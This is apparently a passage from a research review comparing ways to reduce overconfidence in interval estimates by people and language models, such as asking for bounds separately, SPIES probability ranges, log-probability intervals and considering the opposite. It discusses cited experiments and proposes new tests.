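Another problem, shown in the last row of the table, is that the bounds can cross. If each bound's standard deviation across runs is half the interval's average width, and the errors follow a bell curve, about 8% of pairs will cross. If the standard deviation is a quarter of the width, about 1 pair in 400 will.

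People make such mistakes too, even with both questions in front of them. In Mandel and colleagues' first two experiments, about a quarter of the sets of answers were incomplete or had values in an impossible order. After the researchers added reminders that the lowest value should be below the highest, the share fell to 11%. Zhu and Ma (2024) found that asking human forecasters for fractiles was more reliable than asking for the probabilities of fixed ranges, but concluded that fractile questions need better interfaces to prevent errors.

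Mandel and colleagues left the faulty sets out of their analysis, and Hobor and colleagues similarly marked malformed answers from models as invalid. With separate conversations, leaving out crossed pairs, where the lower bound is above the upper, would make the results look better than they are. Bounds are most likely to cross when a model's answers vary most between runs, which probably happens on the questions where its knowledge is weakest. Swapping the bounds is no better, since "90 to 95" would be a very narrow interval for a question on which the model's answers range from 70 to 115. It seems fairest to keep the question, ask for both bounds again, and record how often they cross.

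*A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes using separate sessions for a different purpose. The benchmark asked six models for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the size of various groups of birds. Each group had its own session, so that a model couldn't adjust its answer about a family to match its answer about a genus. But all three percentiles for a group came from the same session, so the benchmark doesn't test the effect of asking for the bounds separately.

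### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have compared a model's coverage on the same questions when it is asked for a single range and when it is asked for each bound separately. Such an experiment would be inexpensive to run. It could use Qin and Andriushchenko's 1,000 forecasting questions and their version of the interval score, which uses the logarithms of the bounds and the outcome. On that scale, a range from 100 to 200 is as wide as one from 1 million to 2 million, so questions about large numbers don't dominate the total.

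Each model would answer every question in four ways:

1. It gives one 90% interval.
2. It gives one 95% interval.
3. In a single reply, it gives a value that it is 95% sure the truth is above and a value that it is 95% sure the truth is below.
4. It answers those two questions in separate conversations.

The second version is included because newer models give wider intervals when the prompt contains a higher number. If the third version scores better than the first but no better than the second, the model may just be reacting to the "95%". If the fourth scores better than the third, one bound was affecting the model's estimate of the other.

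The researchers should also stretch the intervals from the first version, choosing the factor that works best on half of the questions and testing it on the other half. Asking for the bounds separately would be worth the extra conversation only if it beat those stretched intervals. With 1,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a difference in coverage of more than about 4 percentage points, so even an effect a third as large as Soll and Klayman's should be detectable.

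## Assigning probabilities to ranges that cover every outcome

People who give the two bounds separately still have to decide where each one goes. Another approach is to give them the ranges and ask only how likely each one is. People are noticeably less overconfident when they answer this way, even about intervals that similar people produced.

### Judging an interval instead of producing one

Teigen and Jørgensen asked people to judge other participants' 90% intervals. According to Haran and colleagues, the judges thought these intervals were less than 90% likely to contain the true value.

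Hansson and colleagues made a closer comparison with 40 students. Twenty each gave 120 intervals for the populations of countries, 40 each at the 50%, 75% and 100% confidence levels. Each of the other twenty received one person's 120 intervals and judged how likely each interval was to contain the true population. The judges' average confidence exceeded the intervals' coverage by about 10 percentage points, a significantly smaller gap than the first group's. But when the judges then gave their own intervals for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the first group.

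The naive sampling model predicts an even smaller gap for the judges, close to zero. Hansson and colleagues suggest that the other 10 points arise because judges and producers remember some of the same countries. If a producer builds an interval from four countries and the judge happens to think of the same four, all of them fall inside it, so the judge will be as sure as the producer was.

Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, reported two experiments in which judging the same intervals "almost abolished" overconfidence. They used this to develop adaptive interval assessment, a method for getting an interval at a chosen confidence level. A computer proposes an interval around a starting value, which can be the judge's own guess, another person's guess or a random number. The judge estimates how likely the interval is to contain the truth. If the estimate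 is below the target, the computer proposes a wider interval, and if it is above, a narrower one.

To find a 90% interval for Burma's population, the computer might first propose 40 to 60 million, which the judge thinks is 50% likely to contain the true population. It then widens the range to 30 to 70 million, which the judge rates at 75%, and then to 20 to 80 million, which the judge rates at 90%. The computer stops there, and the judge never has to think of a bound.

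Intervals from this procedure were less overprecise than those people produced directly. But if the naive sampling model is right, the procedure should work only as long as people keep thinking of new cases. Someone who uses the same four countries at every step will be satisfied once the interval contains all four, and will end up with the same interval they would have produced directly.

Haran and colleagues also note that the procedure didn't improve the intervals participants later produced in the ordinary way, which were as narrow as before.

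### From probabilities to an interval

Haran and colleagues proposed a method called SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates), in which the judge sees a set of ranges that together cover every possible outcome and gives each one a probability. The probabilities have to add up to 100%. If the quantity has no natural limits, the ranges at the two ends are open, such as "below 40°F" and "110°F or above".

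A short calculation turns these answers into a 90% interval. It starts with the most probable range and adds neighboring ranges while the total stays at or below 90%. It then adds just enough of the next range to reach exactly 90%.

Hu and Simmons (2022), in *Does Constructing A Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, give an example in which someone predicts a percentage and answers like this:

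| Range | Probability |
|---|---|
| 41–50 | 8% |
| 51–60 | 23% |
| 61–70 | 48% |
| 71–80 | 21% |

The 90% interval starts with 61–70, which has a probability of 48%. Adding 51–60 brings the total to 71%, and adding all of 71–80 would bring it to 92%. Reaching 90% takes only 19 of that last range's 21 percentage points, so the interval includes 19/21 of its ten-unit width, or about nine units, and runs from 51 to about 79.

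The same answers yield an interval at any other confidence level. For 50%, the calculation takes the range assigned 48% and a small slice of 51–60, which gives about 60 to 70. People asked directly for an interval often give much the same range whatever the level. SPIES avoids this because the judge is never told the level, and the calculation always gives a wider interval for a higher level.

The calculation is designed to use as few ranges as possible, but the interval with the best expected interval score runs from the 5th to the 95th fractile. The calculation's interval, 51 to 79, leaves 8% of the judge's probability below it and only 2% above. The fractiles are about 46 and 78 if each range's probability is spread evenly within it. By the judge's own probabilities, the fractile interval has an expected score of about 36, against 37 for the calculation's interval (lower is better). The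 difference is small here but would be larger for a lopsided set of answers, so the fractiles are the better choice for anyone who uses the interval score.

### What happened to coverage

Haran and colleagues tested SPIES in three experiments, and coverage was higher than with ordinary 90% ranges in all of them:

| Task | Ordinary ranges | SPIES |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in one month | 74% | 88% |
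| Temperature in Washington in one month | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 54% | 77% |

In the Pittsburgh experiment, the same 103 people used every format. In the Washington experiment, 24 people gave ordinary ranges and 92 others used SPIES. In the experiment about presidents, 334 people answered 16 questions each, half in each format. They knew that every answer lay between 1900 and 1999, and when using SPIES they assigned probabilities to the ten decades in that period.

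The improvement came from wider intervals, since their midpoints were no closer to the truth in any of the experiments. SPIES intervals were 32°F wide for Pittsburgh temperatures, compared with 24°F for ordinary ranges, and 36 years wide for the presidents, compared with 18.

For the presidents, the extra width was probably worth it. At the 90% level, 18 more years of width are offset if misses shrink by an average of 0.9 years per question, counting each hit as a miss of zero. SPIES turned misses into hits on more than a fifth of the questions, which would be enough even if those misses had averaged only about four years.

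It is much less clear that SPIES beats widening every ordinary range by the same factor. If errors followed a bell curve, widening the ranges to match the average width of the SPIES intervals would have given 87% coverage for Pittsburgh and 86% for the presidents, compared with 88% and 77% for SPIES. But a bell curve overstates the coverage from widening, because people also make some enormous errors. For the 95% intervals in Yaniv and Foster's study, a bell curve implies that widening by a factor of about 3.5 would have been enough, but the median participant needed a factor of 17. Widening the actual ranges, question by question, would show whether SPIES does better.

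### Whether people become less certain

Hu and Simmons objected that these experiments changed the measurement together with the treatment, because participants stated one set of intervals directly and the other was calculated. People shown a row of sliders may feel they should move most of them, even those for outcomes they consider impossible. The calculated interval would then be wider even though the person was no less sure.

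Hu and Simmons therefore measured confidence in the same way for everyone. In ten preregistered studies, participants predicted the scores of football and basketball games or the preferences of other people in the survey, such as how many preferred Thanksgiving to Christmas. Some also gave a probability for every range of outcomes, which the researchers call a belief distribution. Then everyone rated their confidence in their best guess and, in most of the studies, said how likely it was to be within a few points of the truth. In one study, they could also bet a 20-cent bonus on their guess, double or nothing.

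Hu and Simmons expected to confirm that belief distributions reduce overconfidence. Instead, the distributions significantly *increased* confidence on at least one measure in seven of the ten studies and significantly reduced it in none. In the football study with the bets, participants thought their guesses had a 60% chance of being within five points of the true score, but only 38% were. Giving a belief distribution raised the stated chance by about four percentage points compared with giving only a best guess, and by about five in two basketball studies. The order made little difference, since confidence rose whether people gave the distribution before or after their best guess.

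In most of the studies that allowed the comparison, the belief distributions still implied wider 90% intervals than people gave directly. So Hu and Simmons reproduced the original finding but got the opposite result on confidence using the same method.

The basketball studies also gave some support to the suspicion about the sliders. One group first ticked every range that might contain the team's score and then assigned probabilities. In the two studies, 62% and 65% of this group gave some probability to ranges they had left unticked.

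Ticking ranges without assigning probabilities did not raise confidence in these studies, so the increase seems to come from assigning them, probably because of where people put the probability. Most participants gave more than half of the probability to the three ranges nearest their best guess, and many gave those three 75% or 90%. Seeing this may have led them to conclude that they had been right. Hu and Simmons also mention earlier experiments in which adding implausible alternatives made people more sure of the leading one.

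One reply is that people can become more confident that a guess is nearly right even as their 90% interval widens. Suppose someone guesses that a team will score 25 points, is 60% sure of being within five, and gives 15 to 35 as a 90% interval. After using the sliders, the same person might be 65% sure of being within five but spread 12% over very high and very low scores, which would widen the 90% interval to perhaps 8 to 42. These beliefs are consistent, and they describe a distribution with a sharper peak and longer tails. The sharper peak would still be a change for the worse, because these participants were already much too confident that their guesses were nearly right.

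The probability people put on unticked ranges may be sincere, because in everyday speech people call things impossible that they would give a 1% chance if pressed. Hu and Simmons report how many people put probability on such ranges, but how much they put there also matters. Ordinary intervals miss often, so the outcomes people leave out clearly do happen. Even if someone assigns probability to those outcomes only because a slider was there, doing so may still improve the interval.

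In the football study, the width of people's intervals was almost unrelated to whether they would bet on their guess. The correlation was −0.05 for intervals they gave directly and −0.11 for those calculated from belief distributions, compared with 0.28 for answers to the simple confidence questions. Giving a belief distribution also did not make people less willing to bet. Across the studies, people who gave one were no better at telling their good guesses from their bad ones.

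Haran and colleagues had one piece of evidence that SPIES changes how people think. Participants who used SPIES for the first eight presidents then gave ordinary ranges averaging 21 years wide for the other eight, while those who began with ordinary ranges gave ranges averaging 16 years. Hu and Simmons could not reproduce this result in a test they describe as cleaner.

The after-effect is fragile even in the work of Haran, who found it. *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, Haran's doctoral dissertation, reports three further experiments in which people saw 100 numbers in random order and then had to describe them, first with SPIES and later with a range that contained exactly 90% of the numbers. In one experiment, practice with SPIES improved the later ranges only when the first set of numbers had been bunched together rather than spread out. In another, it helped only when people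 had seen the numbers for a moderate time, rather than very briefly or for very long. Haran explains this by saying that people become more cautious when they use SPIES to judge ranges that don't fit what they remember. If so, the after-effect depends on a mismatch that many real questions won't produce.

The best-supported claim is the weakest one, that SPIES brings coverage closer to the stated level. Nobody has shown that it does better than uniform widening. There is now fairly strong evidence against the claim that it makes people less certain, at least for members of the public predicting sports and preferences. Hu and Simmons did not test experts.

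That may be enough for someone who only needs a better range. The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in the statistics blog post *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), pointed to Winman's and Haran's papers. He thought that no mathematical correction would work consistently, but that "some psychological manipulations might help a lot". Haran's experiments support his claim about psychological manipulations when it comes to coverage, but his claim about mathematical corrections looks doubtful for language models.

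### Reading a model's probabilities

Log-probabilities may make it possible to fill in the sliders without asking the model about probability. Epstein and colleagues built intervals this way for GPT-4o-mini, whose reply was a single power of ten. The interface showed them the 20 most probable ways for the reply to begin, and they rescaled the probabilities of the numbers among these to add up to 100%. They then collected the most probable numbers until their combined probability reached the stated confidence level, and used the lowest and highest of them as the interval.

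At the 90% level, these intervals contained the true value 85% of the time, compared with 63% for the ones the model wrote, but their interval score was worse.

Part of the reason may be the last step of the method. Suppose that the model's probabilities for a question are:

| Power of ten | 6 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 4% | 3% | 25% | 45% | 17% | 3% | 3% |

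Taking the most probable numbers first gives 13, 12 and 14, for a total of 87%. Adding the next number, 6, brings the total to 91% but more than doubles the width of the interval, which now runs from 6 to 14. The 5th and 95th fractiles of the same probabilities are 11 and 15, an interval half as wide that contains almost as much probability. SPIES avoids this problem because it only adds neighboring ranges.

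The published scores suggest that this happened often or was occasionally extreme. If the log-probability intervals were about the same at the 90% and 95% levels, the two scores imply an average width of about 14 powers of ten. The same calculation gives less than one power of ten for the intervals the model wrote itself. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the log-probability intervals did change somewhat between the levels, and a few very wide ones could account for most of the average.

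Uniform widening did better, with conformal prediction on the model's written intervals scoring about 21, 43 and 109 at the three levels, against 33, 53 and 191 for the log-probabilities. But unlike the log-probabilities, conformal prediction needs a set of past questions with known answers. Epstein and colleagues also describe using past questions to adjust the log-probabilities, by raising each probability to the same power and rescaling. With a power of one half, for example, probabilities of 80% and 20% become 67% and 33%. This is also a form of uniform widening, since it flattens the model's probabilities by the same rule for every question.

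The method works only when the answer is short. If a model has to write "134 million", its first token might be "134", "13" or "about", and the probabilities of these tokens don't form a distribution over sales figures. A researcher would have to follow each possible beginning through to a complete answer, or have the model answer in a code, as Epstein and colleagues did with powers of ten.

### The words a model chooses and the probability it states

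Even for short answers, the probability that a model will write something is not the same as the probability that it is true. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), which tests ways of extracting facts from police crash reports, argues that the first probability reflects the model's choice of words rather than its belief about the event. A model that is certain a crash involved two cars might be equally likely to write "two" or "2", so each would get only 50%. Conversely, a model that post-training has taught to commit to its best answer may write "13" with 98% probability when 12 is nearly as likely to be right.

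Reasoning makes the difference larger. Once a model has written out its reasoning, the answer usually follows from it, so the probabilities at that point mostly reflect how clear the reasoning was. Epstein and colleagues measure this uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. On average, a model's entropy falls after it writes a line of reasoning, even though the reasoning adds no outside facts. Reading the probabilities before the model reasons avoids this problem, but the estimate then can't benefit from the reasoning.

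Asking a model to state its probabilities avoids both problems. The model can reason first, then give one range a 23% chance and another 48%. This also works when developers hide a model's log-probabilities, which is why the crash study had to use it for two leading models. But a stated probability is generated like any other text, so a model may write "80%" because people often do.

No method does best in every existing comparison. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) reviews several. When Meister and colleagues (2025) had models predict how opinions are distributed in a population, the distributions the models stated in words were more accurate than those derived from log-probabilities. In another 2025 study, having models state probabilities for all the candidate answers to a question improved calibration on several sets of questions, most for smaller models, but worsened it for one small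 model on olympiad mathematics. When models rate their confidence in each of several answers separately, the total often exceeds 100%. Haran and colleagues' web page rejected such totals from people, and software can do the same with a model.

Jhang's own experiment resembles SPIES. A model reads about an everyday scene, gives the probability of some conclusion, and gives it again after learning one more fact. For example, wet ground suggests rain, but less so if there is a water-splashing festival nearby. In one version the model gives a single probability, while in the other it lists five candidate probabilities with weights that sum to 1, and Jhang takes the weighted average.

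Asking for five estimates made answers at the extreme ends of the scale less common in all 15 combinations of model and settings, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because a weighted average can be 100% only if every estimate with any weight is 100%. In most cases, the averages also moved less when the model learned the new fact, by as much as 14 points. Since nobody knows the true probabilities in these scenes, the experiment can't show whether the less extreme answers were better. The weights do seem to matter, because when two OpenAI models listed five estimates without them, the estimates were only half as spread out.

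*Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) announces a study that will ask people and models for belief distributions over quantities with known answers. Moore, who helped invent SPIES, plans to compare the spread of each stated distribution with the spread of the true one and count a smaller spread as overprecision. This measure may miss some overconfidence. People in the slider experiments by Soll and colleagues were too confident even though their distributions were about as spread out as the real ones, and a model with the same fault would show almost no overprecision on this measure.

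Models could also be tested with the adaptive procedure of Winman and colleagues, with each interval in a new conversation so that earlier answers don't influence later ones. In the lifespan test by Michael and colleagues, models were on average underconfident about the widest ranges and overconfident about the narrowest. A procedure that stops at 90% confidence would therefore keep widening intervals that were already wide enough, and with a low confidence target it would stop too soon. It has a better chance of working with reasoning models, which were much better calibrated on that test.

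### When the ranges shape the answer

Whoever writes the ranges also tells the judge something about the answer. Haran and colleagues begin their paper with an online calculator from Freddie Mac, an American mortgage company, that helped people decide whether to buy a home. Users had to estimate how fast the home's value would rise, and the calculator rejected any number below zero. But average house prices in the United States fell from 2007 to 2010, at one point by 12% in a year. A set of ranges starting at 0% would likewise have excluded the correct answer.

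People also tend to spread their probability over whatever ranges they see. Fox and Clemen argued in 2005 that people start by giving every range an equal share and then adjust too little for what they know. Splitting one range into four would therefore raise the total probability people assign to the same outcomes.

In the Washington experiment, the width of the ranges strongly affected how large a span of temperatures people treated as possible. Haran and colleagues offered some people ranges of 5°F, some 10°F and some 20°F. The averages they report imply that people gave some probability to about eight of the 5° ranges (about 40°F in total), five of the 10° ranges (about 50°F), or between three and four of the 20° ranges (nearly 70°F).

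This pull towards equal shares can make SPIES look better than it is. In both temperature experiments, the true temperatures fell close to the middle of the ranges offered. For Washington, the scales were centered on about 35°F and the true temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. Someone who knew nothing about Washington's weather and spread probability evenly around the middle would have captured the true temperatures. The question about presidents is a fairer test because the answers were scattered across the century. On that question, the gain in coverage over ordinary ranges was 23 points instead of 45.

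The pull is easy to measure in a model, because the model can answer the same question with different ranges in separate conversations and remember nothing in between. Suppose its answers follow a simple rule:

stated probability = (1 − λ) × belief + λ × share of the ranges

Here λ is the strength of the pull, from 0 for none to 1 for a model that gives every range the same probability. For example, a model with λ at 0.3 might put the chance that a city has more than a million inhabitants at 10% before the pull. If four of the five ranges are above a million, the probabilities it gives them will total 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 80% = 31%. If only one is above a million, the model will give that range 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 20% = 13%.

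A researcher who sees only the two answers can calculate both λ and the model's belief. The answers differ by 18 points and the shares of the ranges differ by 60, so λ is 18/60, or 0.3. Removing the pull from the first answer gives (31% − 24%) / 0.7 = 10%, which is the model's belief. Real answers will be noisier, so the researcher should estimate λ from many questions and use a third set of ranges to test whether the rule holds.

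It would also help to shift the whole scale up for half of the questions and down for the other half, so that the truth is rarely in the middle. If a histogram prompt improves a model's coverage only when the truth is near the middle of the scale, the improvement came from the person who wrote the ranges, and in real use that person doesn't know the answer either. A user could instead ask the model in a separate conversation for the lowest and highest possible values, then extend the scale well beyond both, since those limits are likely to be too narrow as well.

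## Considering the opposite and doubting the first answer

If people search their memory mostly for facts that support their answer, looking for reasons it might be wrong should lower their confidence, especially when there are good reasons to find. Psychologists call this technique *considering the opposite*. Most of the evidence for it comes from tasks where people choose between answers, and little comes from tasks where they give intervals.

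### Reasons against one's own answer

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked volunteers two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The 68 people in the main analysis answered ten questions in the ordinary way, giving a probability between 50% and 100% that each answer was right. For another ten, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option before choosing. Overconfidence fell from 9 percentage points to 3. Average confidence dropped from 72% to 70%, and the share of correct answers rose from 63% to 67%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from better answers, though the rise in correct answers could be due to chance.

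Listing every reason took about three minutes per question. In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer first and then wrote only one or two reasons before stating their confidence:

| Reasons requested | Overconfidence without reasons | Overconfidence with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One supporting the answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points |
| One contradicting it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points |
| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points |

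Writing a contradicting reason significantly improved calibration, though the small drop in overconfidence could have been due to chance. Writing a supporting reason made no difference, presumably because people were already thinking of such reasons. Koriat and colleagues had expected that writing one reason of each kind would also help, but it did not significantly improve calibration. People who wrote both tended to give a contrary reason that only qualified the supporting one.

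Sieck, Merkle and Van Zandt (2007) report in *Option fixation* that later researchers had difficulty reproducing the benefit. They had people choose an answer, then judge separately how likely each option was to be true, as if they had not seen the other one. This reduced overconfidence in two experiments. It makes people take the rejected answer seriously without asking them to argue for it.

### Opposite results and missing facts

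*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which gave the technique its name, applied it to how people judge research. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read studies on whether it deters murder. People usually find more fault with studies that go against their views. Participants showed less of this bias when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result, but not when told to be fair and unbiased. This suggests that a specific instruction can work where a general appeal fails, but it is only indirect evidence about overprecision, which is a different bias.

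In *Known Unknowns*, Walters, Fernbach and colleagues (2015) asked people what they didn't know. In one experiment, 254 people answered eight questions with four options each. Some had to write two reasons for options they had rejected, and others had to write two facts they didn't know that would help them choose, such as whether a certain car was a sedan or an SUV.

| Instruction | Average confidence | Correct answers | Overconfidence |
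|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 38% | 24 points |
| Reasons for rejected options | 61% | 44% | 17 points |
| Missing facts | 57% | 41% | 16 points |

The two instructions seem to have worked differently. Arguing for a rejected option left confidence unchanged but led to more correct answers, probably because some people found a better answer and switched. Listing missing facts made people less confident.

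In another experiment, 250 people answered ten questions without instructions and ten with instructions either to list missing facts or to argue for the other option. Walters and colleagues drew the questions at random from a large database so that they would not be unusually tricky. Listing missing facts reduced overconfidence from 5.5 points to 0.8. Arguing for the other option reduced it from 4.5 to 3.4, which was not a significant change.

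This experiment also tested whether listing missing facts lowered confidence where it was too high. In subjects where people were normally overconfident, such as the calories in foods, it cut overconfidence from 15 points to 7. In subjects where they were already well calibrated or underconfident, such as life expectancy, it lowered confidence by only about one point. The difference between the two groups of subjects narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is the best sign that any of these techniques does more than make people cautious. The result fits awkwardly with the experiments by Soll and colleagues, in which asking people how sure they were of their choice had no effect on average, though naming a particular missing fact may do more than rating one's ignorance.

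### An interval has two opposites

As Walters and colleagues point out, "consider the alternative" doesn't make much sense for an interval, because there is no single rival answer. The truth could lie below the interval or above it, and a reason on one side may lead people to move the interval without widening it. To widen it, they need reasons on both sides. Someone who has put the first hot-air balloon flight between 1800 and 1850 might think of a reason why it was earlier and change the answer to 1775 to 1825. The new interval contains the right year, 1783, but the person is as certain as before, and on another question the reason might point the wrong way.

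Giving the two bounds separately may already prompt people to look for reasons their first answer could be wrong. Giving a full set of probabilities made people more confident in Hu and Simmons's experiments, although researchers had expected it to work similarly.

Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016) ran the closest test of the technique on people's intervals in *Testing Best Practices to Reduce the Overconfidence Bias in Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*. They asked 110 students in Turin to estimate quantities such as the area of Italy. For each quantity, the students gave a lowest and a highest value that they were absolutely sure the truth lay between. The researchers then asked some students whether they could think of any reason the true value might be below their lowest value, and then whether they could think of any reason it might be above their highest. If they could, they had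 to move that bound outward.

Other students considered an imaginary bet on each bound that would lose them 100 euros if the truth lay beyond it and win them 1 euro otherwise. The bet is worth taking only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 101, so anyone who refused it was not sure of the bound and had to move it.

Both methods widened the ranges only a little. This is a weak result for a procedure that required students to widen their ranges if they could think of an explanation. Either the students seldom thought of one, or they moved their bounds only slightly. Walters and colleagues suggest that listing missing facts might work better for intervals, but left this for later research.

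### When contrary reasons are hard to find

Koriat and colleagues asked 66 people for contradicting reasons, and 11 of them wrote only or mostly supporting ones. People seemed to find it harder to write one contradicting reason than to write one supporting reason, or even one of each.

The difficulty of thinking of reasons against an answer may itself affect confidence. According to Sieck and colleagues, people feel surer when facts come to mind easily, because they take this as a sign that they know the subject. Similarly, someone who struggles to think of a reason against an answer may conclude that there are no good ones, when they actually have a poor memory or know little about the subject. Asking for ten reasons could then leave a person more confident than asking for one.

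Listing missing facts has a similar limit, since the people who most need a warning about what they don't know may get the least from it. Walters and colleagues give the example of judging whether a country has nuclear weapons. An analyst who knows that such weapons need enriched uranium can notice that the country's supply is unknown, but someone who has never heard of enriched uranium can't.

A language model has nearly the reverse problem, because it will readily write a plausible objection to almost any answer. When a knowledgeable person searches honestly for an objection and finds none, that is some evidence that the answer is right. A model provides no such evidence if its objections to right and wrong answers are equally fluent.

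### Showing a model other answers

Early work on models' confidence relied on simple prompts. Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that post-trained models' stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers. Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared several prompting methods and found that they helped modestly but left models overconfident. In an early test for *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023), a model asked to reason about its confidence often wrote incorrect justifications of its answer, which reinforced its overconfidence. In the 1980 experiment, by contrast, giving supporting reasons did not worsen people's overconfidence.

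Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, took the idea of showing models alternatives from psychological research on considering the opposite. Nine models answered factual questions, once without options and once by choosing from four. On a hard set of questions, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 45 points to 4, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 75 to 32.

However, the list always included the right answer, so the models got many more questions right. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to 47%. If the models were overconfident at every level of confidence, adding the calibration error to the accuracy gives their average confidence. By this calculation, GPT-4o-mini's confidence fell only from about 83% to 79%, and GPT-4o's from about 80% to 77%. Nearly all of the improvement in calibration therefore came from showing the models the right answer, and very little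 from making them less confident. On an easy set of questions, where seeing the right answer could help less, Chhikara found that calibration became slightly worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo.

For a fairer test, the model should come up with the alternatives itself. One of Tian and colleagues' prompts does this, by asking for several best guesses and the probability that each is right. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, used it as one of the comparisons for a method of their own, *Answer-Free Confidence Estimation*. In that method, a model reads ten questions and estimates how many it could answer correctly, without answering any. It answers them in response to a separate prompt. These are the calibration errors on expert-level science questions, averaged over physics, chemistry and biology:

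| Model | One answer, with confidence | Several guesses, with probabilities | Answers ten, then estimates number right | Estimates number right without answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 43 points | 25 points | 39 points | 17 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 49 points | 19 points | 50 points | 16 points |
| GPT-4o | 37 points | 33 points | 28 points | 16 points |

Listing several guesses helped two of the models a good deal and GPT-4o only slightly. Leaving out the answers helped all three. The last two columns best show the effect of leaving out the answers, since the models gave a number out of ten in both. The comparison suggests that models are more confident in an answer when they have just written it, as the one-sided search explanation would predict.

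The method also made some models underconfident. On college biology, where Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet were right about 90% of the time, leaving out the answers raised Llama 3's calibration error from 5 points to 17 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 8 to 17. Both models gave similar estimates regardless of how accurate they were, so most of the improvement on hard questions may have come from lowering every estimate.

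GPT-4o did better. On questions without answer options, its confidence after answering was 78% for both an easier and a harder set. When it estimated its confidence without answering, it was 75% confident on the easier set, where it got 74% right, and 25% confident on the harder set, where it got 36% right. Its confidence fell mainly on the harder set, where it had been much too high. But Xu and colleagues used only 100 questions from each set, and GPT-4o may simply have recognized the harder set's obscure style.

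A single estimate for ten questions also can't show which answers to doubt. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) describes a way to train a model to state its confidence in each answer before writing it. For intervals, a researcher could ask a model, before it has written any number, how far off its estimate of a quantity is likely to be. The reply would set the width of an interval around an estimate from a separate conversation. There seems to be no published test of this.

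### An opponent's arguments

Someone else can also supply the contrary reasons. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round policy debates between pairs of models. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning. In the later rounds, the models had read their opponent's earlier speeches.

In Prasad and Nguyen's debates, the models' average confidence that they would win rose from 73% after the first speech to 83% after the last. Since only one side can win, the two opponents' confidence should average 50%. In 62% of the debates, both models ended at least 75% sure of winning. When models debated identical copies of themselves, their average confidence rose from 64% to 75%. Even when these models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, it rose from 50% to 57%.

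So reading good objections doesn't by itself make a model less sure. But the models also wrote speeches for their own side throughout, so they gained supporting arguments as well as contrary ones. In Koriat and colleagues' experiment, people who wrote one reason for their answer and one against it did not improve significantly either. No group of models wrote speeches without seeing any opposition, so the opponent's arguments may have lowered confidence while the models' own speeches raised it by more. The models also estimated their chance of winning the debate, which is different from the chance that their position is true.

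### Treating one's own answer as someone else's

A simpler approach is to ask a model about its own answer as if a user had suggested it. In experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, this lowered confidence even without a request for reasons. GPT-5.2 also showed the effect, and its confidence was 8 to 22 points lower, depending on the measure. On math problems with numerical answers, confidence was 10 to 20 points lower on average across six other models.

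Almost anything that lowered the models' confidence would have looked like an improvement in the main test. The models rated all four options for every question, so their confidence in the four should have added up to 100%. It added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as a user's, which is closer but still too high.

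The more important question is whether confidence fell further for wrong answers than for right ones, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no clear difference overall. Some wrong answers did get ratings near zero when presented as the user's and up to 60% when presented as the model's own.

### Asking a model to improve earlier intervals

The only direct result on intervals is discouraging. Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini three intervals that it had given earlier for the same question and presented them as the answers of a group of people. The model had to choose the likeliest interval and then propose a better one, with a reason for each. This was its coverage, averaged over stated levels from 60% to 95%:

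| Questions | Original intervals | Interval it chose | Interval it proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | 18% | 18% | 15% |
| Medical | 60% | 61% | 51% |
| General | 68% | 68% | 59% |

The model's proposed intervals contained the true value less often than the intervals it was supposed to improve. Showing the model nine earlier intervals with different stated confidence levels produced almost the same result.

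This isn't a true test of considering the opposite, because the model never had to say why the truth might lie outside an interval. It reviewed a set of candidates and explained why it preferred one, which is closer to writing supporting reasons. The model may also have read "better" as "more precise". For example, given 10 to 20, 12 to 24 and 15 to 30, a model might propose 15 to 20, the range all three share. That interval would miss more often than any of the three, even though it would look like a sensible compromise.

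If treating an answer as someone else's makes a model more doubtful, presenting it that way should have widened these intervals. Either this doubt doesn't carry over to intervals, or the request for a better answer outweighed it.

### Telling doubt from compliance

A model asked to explain why it might be wrong may lower its confidence simply because the request implies that it should. It would then lower its confidence equally for right and wrong answers. It could do this through imitation, or because post-training rewards going along with what users seem to want.

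People may do something similar. When participants in a study by Koriat and colleagues rated the strength of their reasons, their stated confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer, but at −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it. Having to look for contrary reasons seems to have made people less confident in general, but they still paid little attention to how strong those reasons were.

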